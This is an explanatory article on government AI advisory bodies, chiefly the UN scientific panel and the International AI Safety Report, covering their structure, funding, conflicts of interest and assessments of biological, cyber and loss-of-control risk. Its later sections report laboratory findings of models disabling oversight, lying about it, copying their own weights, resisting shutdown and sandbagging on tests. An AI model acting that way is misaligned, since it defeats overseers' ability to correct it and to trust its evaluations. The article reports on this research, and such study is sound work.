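# Government AI Advisory Bodies and Their Assessments of Near-Term AI Risk

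## What these bodies are and what they mean by near-term risk

A government AI advisory body is a group of experts whom governments appoint or mandate to advise them on what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and what harm it could cause. It has no power to make rules. It usually produces a scientific assessment, which reviews existing research for policymakers and sets out what researchers know, where they disagree and what remains unknown. In late 2023, governments began to commission assessments of the most capable AI systems. There are now two international series, one that grew out of a summit in Britain that year and one written by a panel that the United Nations (UN) created. National committees, individual advisers and commissioned studies provide further assessments.

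Some of these assessments mention catastrophe. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), forty experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, wrote in its *Preliminary Report* that the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and effective methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The sentence gives no probability, and no date beyond the words "looking ahead". The executive summary, where it appears, doesn't quantify "catastrophic" in deaths or money. The harms the panel describes there differ greatly in size. Its first example is novices using AI for malicious ends in fields from fraud and disinformation to biotechnology, and a few lines later it discusses highly autonomous AI systems, which nobody has a reliable method of controlling.

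So the panel asserts that AI could lead to catastrophe in at least one way that present methods do not rule out. People dispute that claim, but it includes no date or probability, so it does not show that UN experts expect a disaster by 2030. The sentence is also poor evidence of what any single member believes, since the panel describes its text as a broad consensus and does not expect any member to endorse every point.

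### Where official advice comes from

Official advice on AI comes from four kinds of source: international scientific panels, standing national committees, individual government advisers and one-off commissioned reports.

The UN's advisory body is an international scientific panel whose members serve in a personal capacity. It covers non-military AI in annual reports, with thematic briefs (short assessments of one topic) in between. Its work must be "policy-relevant but not prescriptive", so it can set out evidence and options but not recommend a policy. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares AI with climate and biodiversity in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). In all three fields, governments want science that fits political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence.

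The *International AI Safety Report* is similar to the UN panel's work but is organised differently. A team of more than thirty, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). An Expert Advisory Panel, with nominees from over thirty countries and international organisations, gives the team technical feedback. Like the UN panel, the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Its scope is narrower, covering "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaving most questions of human rights, fairness and privacy to others. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and two of the panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 report, so a warning that appears in both carries less weight than two independent opinions would.

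A standing national committee works for one government year after year. The US Congress provided for the National AI Advisory Committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the committee first met in 2022. An individual government adviser is an official such as the UK's Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who advises the prime minister and cabinet. Much of that advice stays private, but the adviser's office also publishes reports, such as *Future Risks of Frontier AI* in October 2023. For a one-off commissioned report, a government pays outsiders to study a question. The US State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a small American company, in 2022, and the company published its study of risks from advanced AI in 2024.

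The rule against recommending policy applies only to the two international efforts. The US committee exists to make recommendations, and Gladstone AI proposed legal limits on the computing power companies may use to train models.

| Source of advice | Kind | Creator | Year | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | International scientific panel | UN General Assembly | 2025 | Annual reports and thematic briefs |
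| International AI Safety Report | International scientific panel, under one chair | UK government, on a mandate from the Bletchley summit | 2023 | Full reports and shorter Key Updates |
| US National AI Advisory Committee | Standing national committee | US Congress | Act of 2020, first meeting 2022 | Recommendations to the president |
| UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser | Individual adviser | UK government | 1964 | Advice to prime minister and cabinet |
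| Gladstone AI study | One-off commissioned report | US State Department | Commissioned 2022, published 2024 | One report with an action plan |

Three other sorts of institution publish on AI risk and are easy to mistake for advisers. A testing institute produces new evidence by experiment, whereas an advisory body mostly reviews what others have found. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, has tested leading models on the steps an AI system would need to take to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power. The same institute houses the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two roles overlap in practice. A regulator, such as the European Union's AI Office, enforces rules. A parliamentary committee consists of elected politicians, who question witnesses and press ministers for answers. They may learn a great deal about AI through this work, but they are not chosen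 for their knowledge of it.

### From Bletchley to the UN panel

The international assessments began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where governments mandated a shared base of evidence on advanced AI. Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. It added Key Updates to stay current between editions, and the second of these, in November 2025, covered risk management. The second full report came out in February 2026 and drew on research from before December 2025. UN member states agreed in the 2024 Global Digital Compact to create their own panel, and the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. The panel first met in March 2026 and released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, five days before governments opened the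 first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. A thematic brief on loss of control followed in September, and one on what countries need in order to benefit from AI, which the UN Innovation Network lists as *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, followed in November. The panel plans its next annual report for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### The terms

Even the definition of "AI" is disputed. The UN panel describes AI systems as machine systems that, broadly, perceive, learn and act, and that infer from inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this wording leaves out the people who design and train the systems. The objection is relevant to risk because, as Salvaggio points out, the panel itself traces harm chiefly to people's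 decisions about design and deployment, in a line deep in the same report.

**General-purpose AI** is AI that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide variety of tasks. A chatbot that writes code, summarises contracts and drafts poems is general-purpose, unlike a chess program. Bengio and colleagues also include models that predict the structure of many classes of biological molecule, because researchers can adapt them to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact.

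An **AI agent** is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal, using tools, with little human supervision. It might create files, take actions on websites or hand part of a job to other agents. Agents matter to these assessments because they may act on their own errors, while a chatbot's error usually does damage only if a person acts on it.

**Misalignment** means that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. Nobody has to design it that way. Bengio and colleagues describe two routes:

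- In *goal misspecification*, developers reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, and no better at producing correct ones.
- In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

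"Goal" here means a pattern in behaviour. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities, including deception, by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and assume nothing about whether the system is conscious.

**Loss of control** has two official definitions, one stricter than the other. The UN panel's September brief applies the term whenever people cannot reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts autonomously. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Suppose an agent escapes its restrictions for a week, and its operators cannot reliably restrain it but eventually shut it down. This could be a loss of control under the UN definition but not under the stricter one, because the operators regained control. The difference in definitions may explain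 part of any apparent disagreement between the two bodies about whether loss of control has already happened. The UN definition is more useful for describing incidents, provided that readers do not take it to mean a permanent loss.

**Catastrophic risk** is the chance of harm on a very large scale, but there is no agreed threshold for "very large". Laws tend to need one, and California's 2025 statute on frontier AI sets it at death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Many people who use the term in debates about AI mean something far larger.

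**Existential risk**, the chance of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss, is a small part of catastrophic risk. An engineered epidemic that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it. A body that warns of catastrophe is therefore not warning of extinction unless it says so.

### How bad, how likely, how soon

A statement about risk can describe how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, and how soon it could come. People often confuse these, but knowing one is little help in judging the others.

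A risk can rate very differently on severity and likelihood, as Bengio and colleagues' treatment of loss of control shows. They report wide disagreement about its likelihood, with some experts finding outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible and others calling them implausible. Such outcomes would require AI systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity in those systems to use the capability that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Someone who doubts any one of these three conditions will rate the overall likelihood low, however bad the result would be.

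In February 2026, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for such scenarios but were improving in relevant areas. They cited a finding that the length of task an agent can complete on its own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Five months later, the UN panel gave a doubling time of four to seven months for certain software tasks. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies task length by about eleven, while doubling every four months multiplies it by sixty-four. Even a perfect measurement of this trend would not show when people might lose control of an AI system, because it would not show how long a task the system would have to manage first.

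"Near-term" has no official length either. Bengio and colleagues look ahead as far as 2030, and about five years from the date of a statement is a reasonable working definition. Estimates over longer periods can mislead about near-term risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI and a senior adviser to the 2026 report, told BBC radio in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. That is a grave outcome with a far from negligible probability, but the estimate covers three decades. If the danger were the same in every year, the chance for the first five years would be roughly 2 to 4 per cent. If it lay mostly in the later decades, when systems would presumably be more capable, the five-year figure could be close to zero. Hinton's estimate is compatible with either, so it is also compatible with the view that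 the risk is grave but distant.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) can fairly be described as holding the reverse view, that the risk is near but modest. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they write about events at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic that had already taken place, so for them "how soon" is settled, at least for incidents of that size. But the two computer scientists are best known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects spread over decades and which societies can manage much as they have managed other technologies. Both also contributed to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Kapoor in its writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

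What a government can do with a body's assessment depends on whether it covers severity, likelihood or timing. Severity and likelihood together suggest how much effort a risk deserves. Timing determines whether officials can wait for better evidence, a difficulty that both international bodies call the evidence dilemma. The UN panel's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, does not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel added that this uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

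## Who appoints the members, who pays, and who can change the text

Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and has final responsibility for it. He also co-chairs the UN panel, but there he is one of forty members, and a majority can overrule him. Governments helped choose the experts for both but cannot change either text. By contrast, at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the best-known example of scientists advising the world's governments, governments approve the summary line by line.

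| Step | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the experts | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes forty names; the General Assembly appoints them | A bureau that governments elect picks the authors |
| Drafting | Thirty-three writers under one chair | Forty members in seven working groups | Expert authors |
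| Commenting on drafts | Government nominees, senior advisers, companies, civil society | Mostly other panel members | Experts and governments |
| Last word on the text | The chair | The members, by broad consensus | Governments, for the summary |
| Time for a full report | About a year | A year, but four months for the first | Six to seven years |

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley mandated the report, and the UK government appointed Bengio to produce it. The post gave him authority over the report's scope and the choice of writers and senior advisers, according to Kahl's *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026), a newsletter essay based on official records. For the 2026 edition, he had two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of twenty-four other people.

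Outside specialists read the early drafts. The team then sent a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, to twenty-four senior advisers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the companies whose systems the report assesses could object before publication. The writers then took up comments "where appropriate", so they decided which ones to accept.

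The Expert Advisory Panel is the only formal channel for governments, and its members give technical feedback only. A nominee who thinks a passage overstates the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks can send the writers a study with contrary evidence, but cannot delete the passage. A country's name in the list of nominators does not show that its government accepts the text. The 2026 list includes China and the European Union but not the United States.

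Bengio and colleagues write that the team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, but also that the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for it. These statements could conflict if a writer disagreed with the chair. Bengio would then presumably have the last word, since he is responsible for the report and chose the writers. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any other contributor. His role is therefore closer to an editor's than an author's, in that he is responsible for whether the report describes the research fairly. This allows sceptics such as Kapoor and Narayanan to contribute without endorsing the whole report.

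Britain bears much of the cost. In April 2025 the UK government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded, without inviting competing bids. According to Kahl, the government's first reason was that Mila had a "unique relationship" with the chair, because the report needed researchers and writers who answered to him and Mila could employ them. The 2026 report lists fourteen people in the secretariat, of whom nine work for the UK government's AI Security Institute and five for Mila. The UK government also appointed the chair. It has no formal say over the wording, but it decides whether there is money for another edition.

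### The UN panel

The General Assembly created the UN panel by consensus in resolution 79/325. The resolution provides for updates to the Assembly up to twice a year, in addition to the annual reports and thematic briefs. A June draft (United Nations, 2025) already provided for forty members serving three-year terms "in their personal capacity", meaning that they speak only for themselves. As UN "experts on mission", members also promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

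The open call for members ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The main criterion was expertise in AI and related fields, and the UN also weighed discipline, geography, gender and nominations from member states. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended forty people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The list had exactly as many names as the panel had seats, so the selection was in effect made before the list reached the Assembly. The panel has nineteen women and twenty-one men. China, Germany and the United States each have two nationals on it, and no other country has more than one, although the US government has refused to take part.

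The panel depends on donations. In the panel's *Preliminary Report*, the secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy funded from the fortune of eBay's founder, for money and in-kind support. It writes that without this support the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". In June 2026, Bengio told the General Assembly that in-person meetings were vital and needed continued funding.

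Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, coordinates the secretariat. Member states had not wanted this office to run it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article by Tony Oweke, the former negotiator. UN agencies compete for mandates and donors, and governments preferred to draw on a working group of all the agencies that deal with AI. The final arrangement combines the two, with Gill's office in the lead and staff from other agencies taking part. Three people from the United Nations University help edit and draft. They report to the panel on the substance of the text and to their university on administrative matters. The United Nations describes the secretariat's role as "enabling" and says the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

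Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, explained the drafting to the General Assembly on 19 June. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) is a machine-made transcript of their account. There were seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and members ranked them by where they could contribute most. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no extra say. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, met weekly to settle urgent questions. Most members had two or three meetings a week.

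At a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, the members discussed what would happen if one of them objected to a conclusion strongly enough to hold up the whole report. They decided that each member would read the finished text and give a "go" or "no-go". A refusal would appear at the end of the report but would not stop publication. Nobody refused, which is some evidence that no member found the text intolerable, but weak evidence that they agreed with it, because under the disclaimer members did not have to endorse every point. The disclaimer describes their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous".

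Ressa drew a stronger conclusion from the need for consensus. She told the delegates that forty scientists who must agree "build toward the center", so the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That would follow if every member had to accept every sentence, because each would then be at least as worried as the text. But the rule from Madrid lets a majority keep a sentence that some members think too strong, and Bengio described the text as sometimes resting on what "a sufficient majority" accepted. A reader can therefore treat the report as a rough midpoint of the panel's opinion, but cannot tell from it how far the members on either side would go.

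### What government approval buys

Governments help define the IPCC's questions, review its drafts, and approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence and for the scientific conclusions. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, call the line-by-line approval the IPCC's most serious independence problem.

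In return, a government whose delegation has gone through the summary, had the chance to object and accepted the final wording cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of activists. Negotiators who disagree about policy can at least start from the same text. Neither AI assessment has this advantage. Each carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of governments, and a government that dislikes a finding can reply that it never agreed to it.

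Government approval can weaken a report, since a government with something to lose can press for softer wording, and it also delays publication. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, and the equivalent body for biodiversity takes about three. Several rounds of expert review also take years, but they make the reports more reliable. Oweke writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

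A six-year cycle is poorly suited to AI. If the length of task that AI agents can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than a thousandfold over that period, and the first chapters would describe systems that nobody used any more. The UN panel went from its first meeting to a published report in four months, but Ressa told the Assembly that members had "roughly a month to argue this all out". Bengio spoke of consulting outside experts as something the panel might set up later. Oweke points out that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released its first brief in September as an "advance unedited version".

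Some designs fall between these two. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025) proposed that experts draft the annual report and that a council of forty member states be able to review it. This was meant to combine scientific independence with political legitimacy, but governments did not create the council.

### The split among governments, and the missing rules

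That outcome followed a dispute between richer and poorer countries. According to Oweke, the bloc of developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel, so that they could give guidance on its administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating its experts. The countries of the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, so this is one side's account, but France's delegate told the General Assembly in June that France had sought complete independence for the panel when governments were drawing up its mandate.

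Both positions make sense. A country with no leading AI company and few specialists cannot easily check the panel's findings, so it may want some influence over its members. But giving 193 governments the right to guide the panel would include the home states of the largest AI companies, which have the most to lose from an unwelcome finding.

Governments still try to influence the panel's work through requests. At the June briefing, Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc and China, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". Bengio answered that the panel makes no recommendations, because if it did, it "would be very quickly politicized". India wanted as much attention for the opportunities of AI as for its risks. Many delegations pressed for help in building their own capacity to use AI, and in November the panel published a brief on that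 subject. A panel that must be "policy-relevant" has to listen to governments to some degree, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it was responding to pressure or choosing a question that mattered to most of its readers.

The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles for running the panel and, in Oweke's account, adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". The resolution includes no process for deciding the panel's rules of procedure. In the climate and biodiversity bodies, a plenary of all member states decides these rules, which cover conflicts of interest, the preparation and approval of reports, decision-making and the roles of experts, and a bureau administers them. The UN panel's bureau, which consists of the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, has to both write and administer the rules.

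In Madrid, the members settled how to handle a basic disagreement a month after they had started work and less than three months before their deadline. The rule was reasonable, but the members were setting it for themselves. In June, the UK's delegate asked whether the panel would publish its methodology and how panellists and non-panellists had shared the drafting. Ressa replied that the drafting was collective and that any member could challenge the language, add evidence or register an objection. Neither co-chair promised to publish a methodology.

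### Company employees, donors and overlapping posts

Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel, but there was wide agreement that technology companies should have none. That principle is harder to apply to appointments, because many of the people who know most about the leading AI systems work for the companies that build them.

The United States chose to include company employees on its National AI Advisory Committee. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directs the secretary of commerce to set up the committee and appoint its members, and calls for members from universities, companies, non-profit and civil rights organisations, and federal laboratories. The first twenty-seven members, whom the Commerce Department named in April 2022, included employees of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Congress relied on a balance of interests within the committee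 rather than trying to keep interests out. In the preamble to its rules for the scientific panel that supports the AI Act, the European Union (2025) instead wrote that the experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models.

The UN panel falls between the two. Its members serve as individuals, but by Oweke's count, four of the forty work primarily for large US technology firms. He adds that critics have accused some of these firms of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two company employees on the panel: Joëlle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory that applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian work and health. The United Nations' own *Panel Members* page lists the private sector among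 the members' backgrounds.

Four members out of forty are too few to get a sentence adopted or to block one. They may have more influence in the working groups, which write the first drafts. If each member joined one group, the average group had fewer than six people, so one well-informed company employee could strongly influence what the group treated as established. Excluding the four would not remove industry's influence, because companies also fund much academic research on AI. Oweke thinks this funding tilts the field towards commercial applications and away from the study of AI's effects on society. A panel that reviews existing research reflects that tilt, whoever its members are.

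At the June briefing, the European Union's delegate said that many members had affiliations with technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes, and asked how the panel handled conflicts of interest and whether those organisations could see its deliberations. According to the UN transcript, Ressa replied that governments and companies would naturally watch the panel closely, which she considered healthy and distinct from interference. To guard against interference, she said, the panel had continuing disclosure of conflicts, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff and strict limits on who could attend meetings or read documents. She added that members raised concerns about undue influence openly among themselves.

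These safeguards are internal, and outsiders have to take them largely on trust. The United Nations requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. Kahl reports that the UN assessed the declarations before nomination and agreed on remedies where necessary, including keeping a member out of a particular discussion. Kahl considers this good practice. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel has published neither the members' declarations nor the size and conditions of the donations, though they add that this is not evidence of capture.

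Other scientific bodies differ in how much they publish about their experts' interests. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. The UN panel also keeps declarations confidential. Tucker and colleagues want it to publish them and to create a standing committee with rules on recusal. The committee seems the more useful reform, because publishing a declaration tells readers that a conflict exists but does not stop the member from taking part.

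A more serious allegation appeared in the British newspaper Byline Times on 25 September 2026. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the supposedly independent panel was close to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest, but only the word "conflicts" is in quotation marks. Officials may have confirmed that members had declared interests, which would be routine because UN rules require it, or they may have conceded that an interest had affected the panel's work, which would be damaging. The headline does not establish the latter.

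The panel's public defence is Ressa's statement, made three months earlier, that its findings "must remain the independent scientific judgment" of its members. Ressa was answering the European Union's question about affiliations, not the newspaper's allegation about donors.

Four days before the article appeared, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on an incident involving OpenAI's agents. In the accompanying press release, the panel blamed neglected cybersecurity basics and raised a graver worry about how developers train agents. The alleged ties to OpenAI therefore did not stop the panel from criticizing the company. But a donor can have reasons to welcome warnings about AI, including a sincere fear of it, so the criticism does not settle whether donors influenced the panel's priorities. To settle that, outsiders would need to know who gave what, on what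 terms, and how the panel chose its topics.

Bengio's posts raise a separate problem. Besides his two chairs, he sits on the European Union's scientific panel, advises the Canadian government and is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded. In July 2025 he also joined the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute runs. The fund later awarded LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months for a project that Bengio leads. Kahl raises these as questions for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. Even if each institution checks its own decision properly, there may be nobody to check how the posts affect one another.

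In reply to a question in the House of Lords in October 2026, the UK government said that the advisory board has no role in selecting grants and that the money goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally. It did not answer the parts of the question about what interests the board's members had declared and what recusal arrangements had applied.

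## How a panel turns evidence into a statement about catastrophe

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so any statement the two international panels make about one is an inference from indirect evidence, such as a test score, a laboratory experiment, or a crime that did limited damage. Both reports make such inferences about three risks: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control.

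### Help with biological weapons

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Troubleshooting depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn in the lab and written instructions leave out. A novice with a textbook could fail without it, so a model that supplies some of it removes an obstacle. But the test measured the quality of the model's advice, and a beginner might still fail to carry it out.

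Researchers run uplift studies to measure what people can do with such advice. One group of volunteers uses an AI system and a comparison group has only the internet, because critics ask what AI adds beyond a search engine. Asking volunteers to make a weapon could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers set a harmless substitute task, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. Early studies found no effect, or a small one that could generally be explained by chance. A later study by Anthropic found that AI without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with substitute tasks for acquiring a weapon.

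Bengio and colleagues call this evidence mixed. They point out that the early studies were small, may have had unrepresentative participants and went out of date as models improved. They also want larger studies to confirm the newer result.

AI can help with design as well as advice. Researchers used a model trained on biological data to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, though the virus infects bacteria, not people. One survey found that 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. In another survey, only 3 per cent of 375 tools had any safeguards.

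In 2025 several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic reported no definitive evidence that its Claude Opus 4 model had reached the danger threshold in the company's safety policy, and OpenAI described its own safeguards as precautionary. It is sensible to add safeguards when a company lacks evidence that a model is safe, but a government can learn little from that decision about the size of the danger.

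Even with good advice, a would-be attacker needs equipment, regulated materials and the ability to carry out complex procedures. Some experts think these requirements remain serious barriers for novices. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to assess how much such barriers still hold people back. They claim only that AI makes some steps easier, which their evidence supports.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers engineered biological agents in a few lines, in a list of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It writes that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying these agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The panel is firmer about the direction of the effect than Bengio and colleagues, who found the studies of novices mixed, and it doesn't name the studies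 it relies on there. Because its mandate excludes military uses, it doesn't consider whether AI could help a government's weapons programme.

Yet in the executive summary, the panel warns of "catastrophic outcomes" and then lists biotechnology among its examples. Someone who read only the summary would not learn how little the panel felt able to conclude.

### Cyberattack

Panels assessing the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks can study real crimes as well as tests. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted in real software, plus some that were already there. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Criminals could also buy ready-made AI tools and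 AI-generated ransomware on underground markets.

Other results were less alarming. One system placed in the top 3 per cent in a high-school-level contest but solved nothing in a professional one. Agents that attempted long attacks issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, or failed to recover from simple errors. When Bengio and colleagues finished their review, nobody had reported a real-world attack that AI had carried out alone from start to finish.

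The panel inferred that AI was mostly making existing kinds of cyberattack faster and larger. It thought AI was "very likely" to have contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes, but AI's role in data and password theft appeared limited. The panel did not conclude that AI had made cyberattacks more frequent overall, because better detection could also explain a rise in recorded attacks. It also left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

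Five months later, the UN panel had stronger evidence, much of it from Anthropic's Mythos model. Advanced models had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending two malformed packets. They had found another flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. Security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from between 20 and 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year.

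The panel also uses firmer wording. It calls these capabilities "dangerous" and says they could automatically find and exploit flaws faster than human teams can. Timing probably explains most of the difference between the two reports, since Bengio and colleagues used only evidence published before December 2025.

The new evidence is mainly about finding flaws, and attackers can no longer use a flaw once defenders have repaired it. The 423 fixes in Firefox are a sign of a dangerous capability, but they also made the browser safer. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would need such a model and an unrepaired flaw in a system on which many lives depend, and would have to do the damage before the operators could restore the service. Neither report estimates how often those conditions would coincide. The evidence that the capability is growing is strong, but the link from that capability to mass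 death is largely hypothetical.

### Loss of control

Nearly all the evidence on loss of control in the two reports comes from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers gave AI models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about what they had done when the researchers confronted them. In another study, a model copied code and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) to new servers after researchers had presented them as its own.

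These experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. An instruction to succeed at all costs arguably encourages it.

Bengio and colleagues report these results alongside the models' failures. The models failed on longer tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computing, which a system would probably need to pass to copy itself widely. When models misbehaved, they typically failed in basic ways or the researchers caught them. A severe loss of control would require many abilities working together for long periods outside the laboratory, which was beyond the systems of the time. Bengio and colleagues add that there is not enough evidence to determine whether the observed misbehaviour would develop into a severe loss of control.

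The UN panel cites similar experiments, including some in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Its conclusion instead says that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. The point about guarantees is true but weak, since there is no scientific guarantee that a human employee will follow instructions either. Officials would need to know how often agents disobey, how much harm results, and whether anyone can stop them in time.

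The panel has a better argument about oversight. If nobody can reliably detect a model that is hiding its abilities or intentions, a clean test result offers little reassurance. The panel also describes how this problem could grow. Developers reportedly use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would leave people trying to control systems that might outsmart them. On one set of AI research tasks, agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The panel treats those results as a minimum because models have improved since.

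Bengio and colleagues state that the systems they reviewed could not cause a severe loss of control, and that some experts find the extreme outcomes implausible. The UN panel's passages on loss of control include neither statement, though the panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement. Someone who reads only the UN report could therefore think experts agree more than they do.

### The evidence dilemma

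In all three cases, both panels are more confident about what AI can do than about what harm will follow. They say this leaves governments with an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench a rule that does no good, but by the time the evidence is conclusive, the harm may already have happened.

Researchers doing a biological uplift study have to recruit volunteers, design a lawful task, run the study and publish it, and by then companies may have released a better model. If the old model gave no useful help, that is weak evidence about the new one. Faster studies would shorten the delay but still leave uncertainty, because only a real attack would settle the matter, and that is what the government wants to prevent.

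The dilemma leaves open which mistake is worse. The UN panel observes that mistakes with AI are not always reversible, which favours acting early. A government cannot undo an epidemic, but it can repeal a useless rule, even if entrenched rules are hard to remove. However, this reasoning would justify precautions against any sufficiently terrible disaster, however improbable. To decide how much precaution is worthwhile, officials need at least a rough idea of likelihood, and neither report gives a probability of catastrophe.

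Bengio and colleagues also chose to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, because the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest. Weak evidence in their report is therefore expected and does not necessarily reflect careless work. For the same reason, the space they give a risk does not indicate how likely they think it is.

### Why it matters that models recognise tests

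Reliable tests before release would let governments escape part of the dilemma, because a laboratory could detect a dangerous ability before it did any damage. But AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. The UN panel calls this evaluation awareness.

Researchers have sometimes seen this in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 answered questions from a test of dangerous capabilities after reading that a high score might lead developers to remove some of its abilities. In its chain of thought, o3 wrote that the task might be a test of alignment and discussed whether to "purposely sabotage" its performance to get deployed. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that a high score would restrict their deployment.

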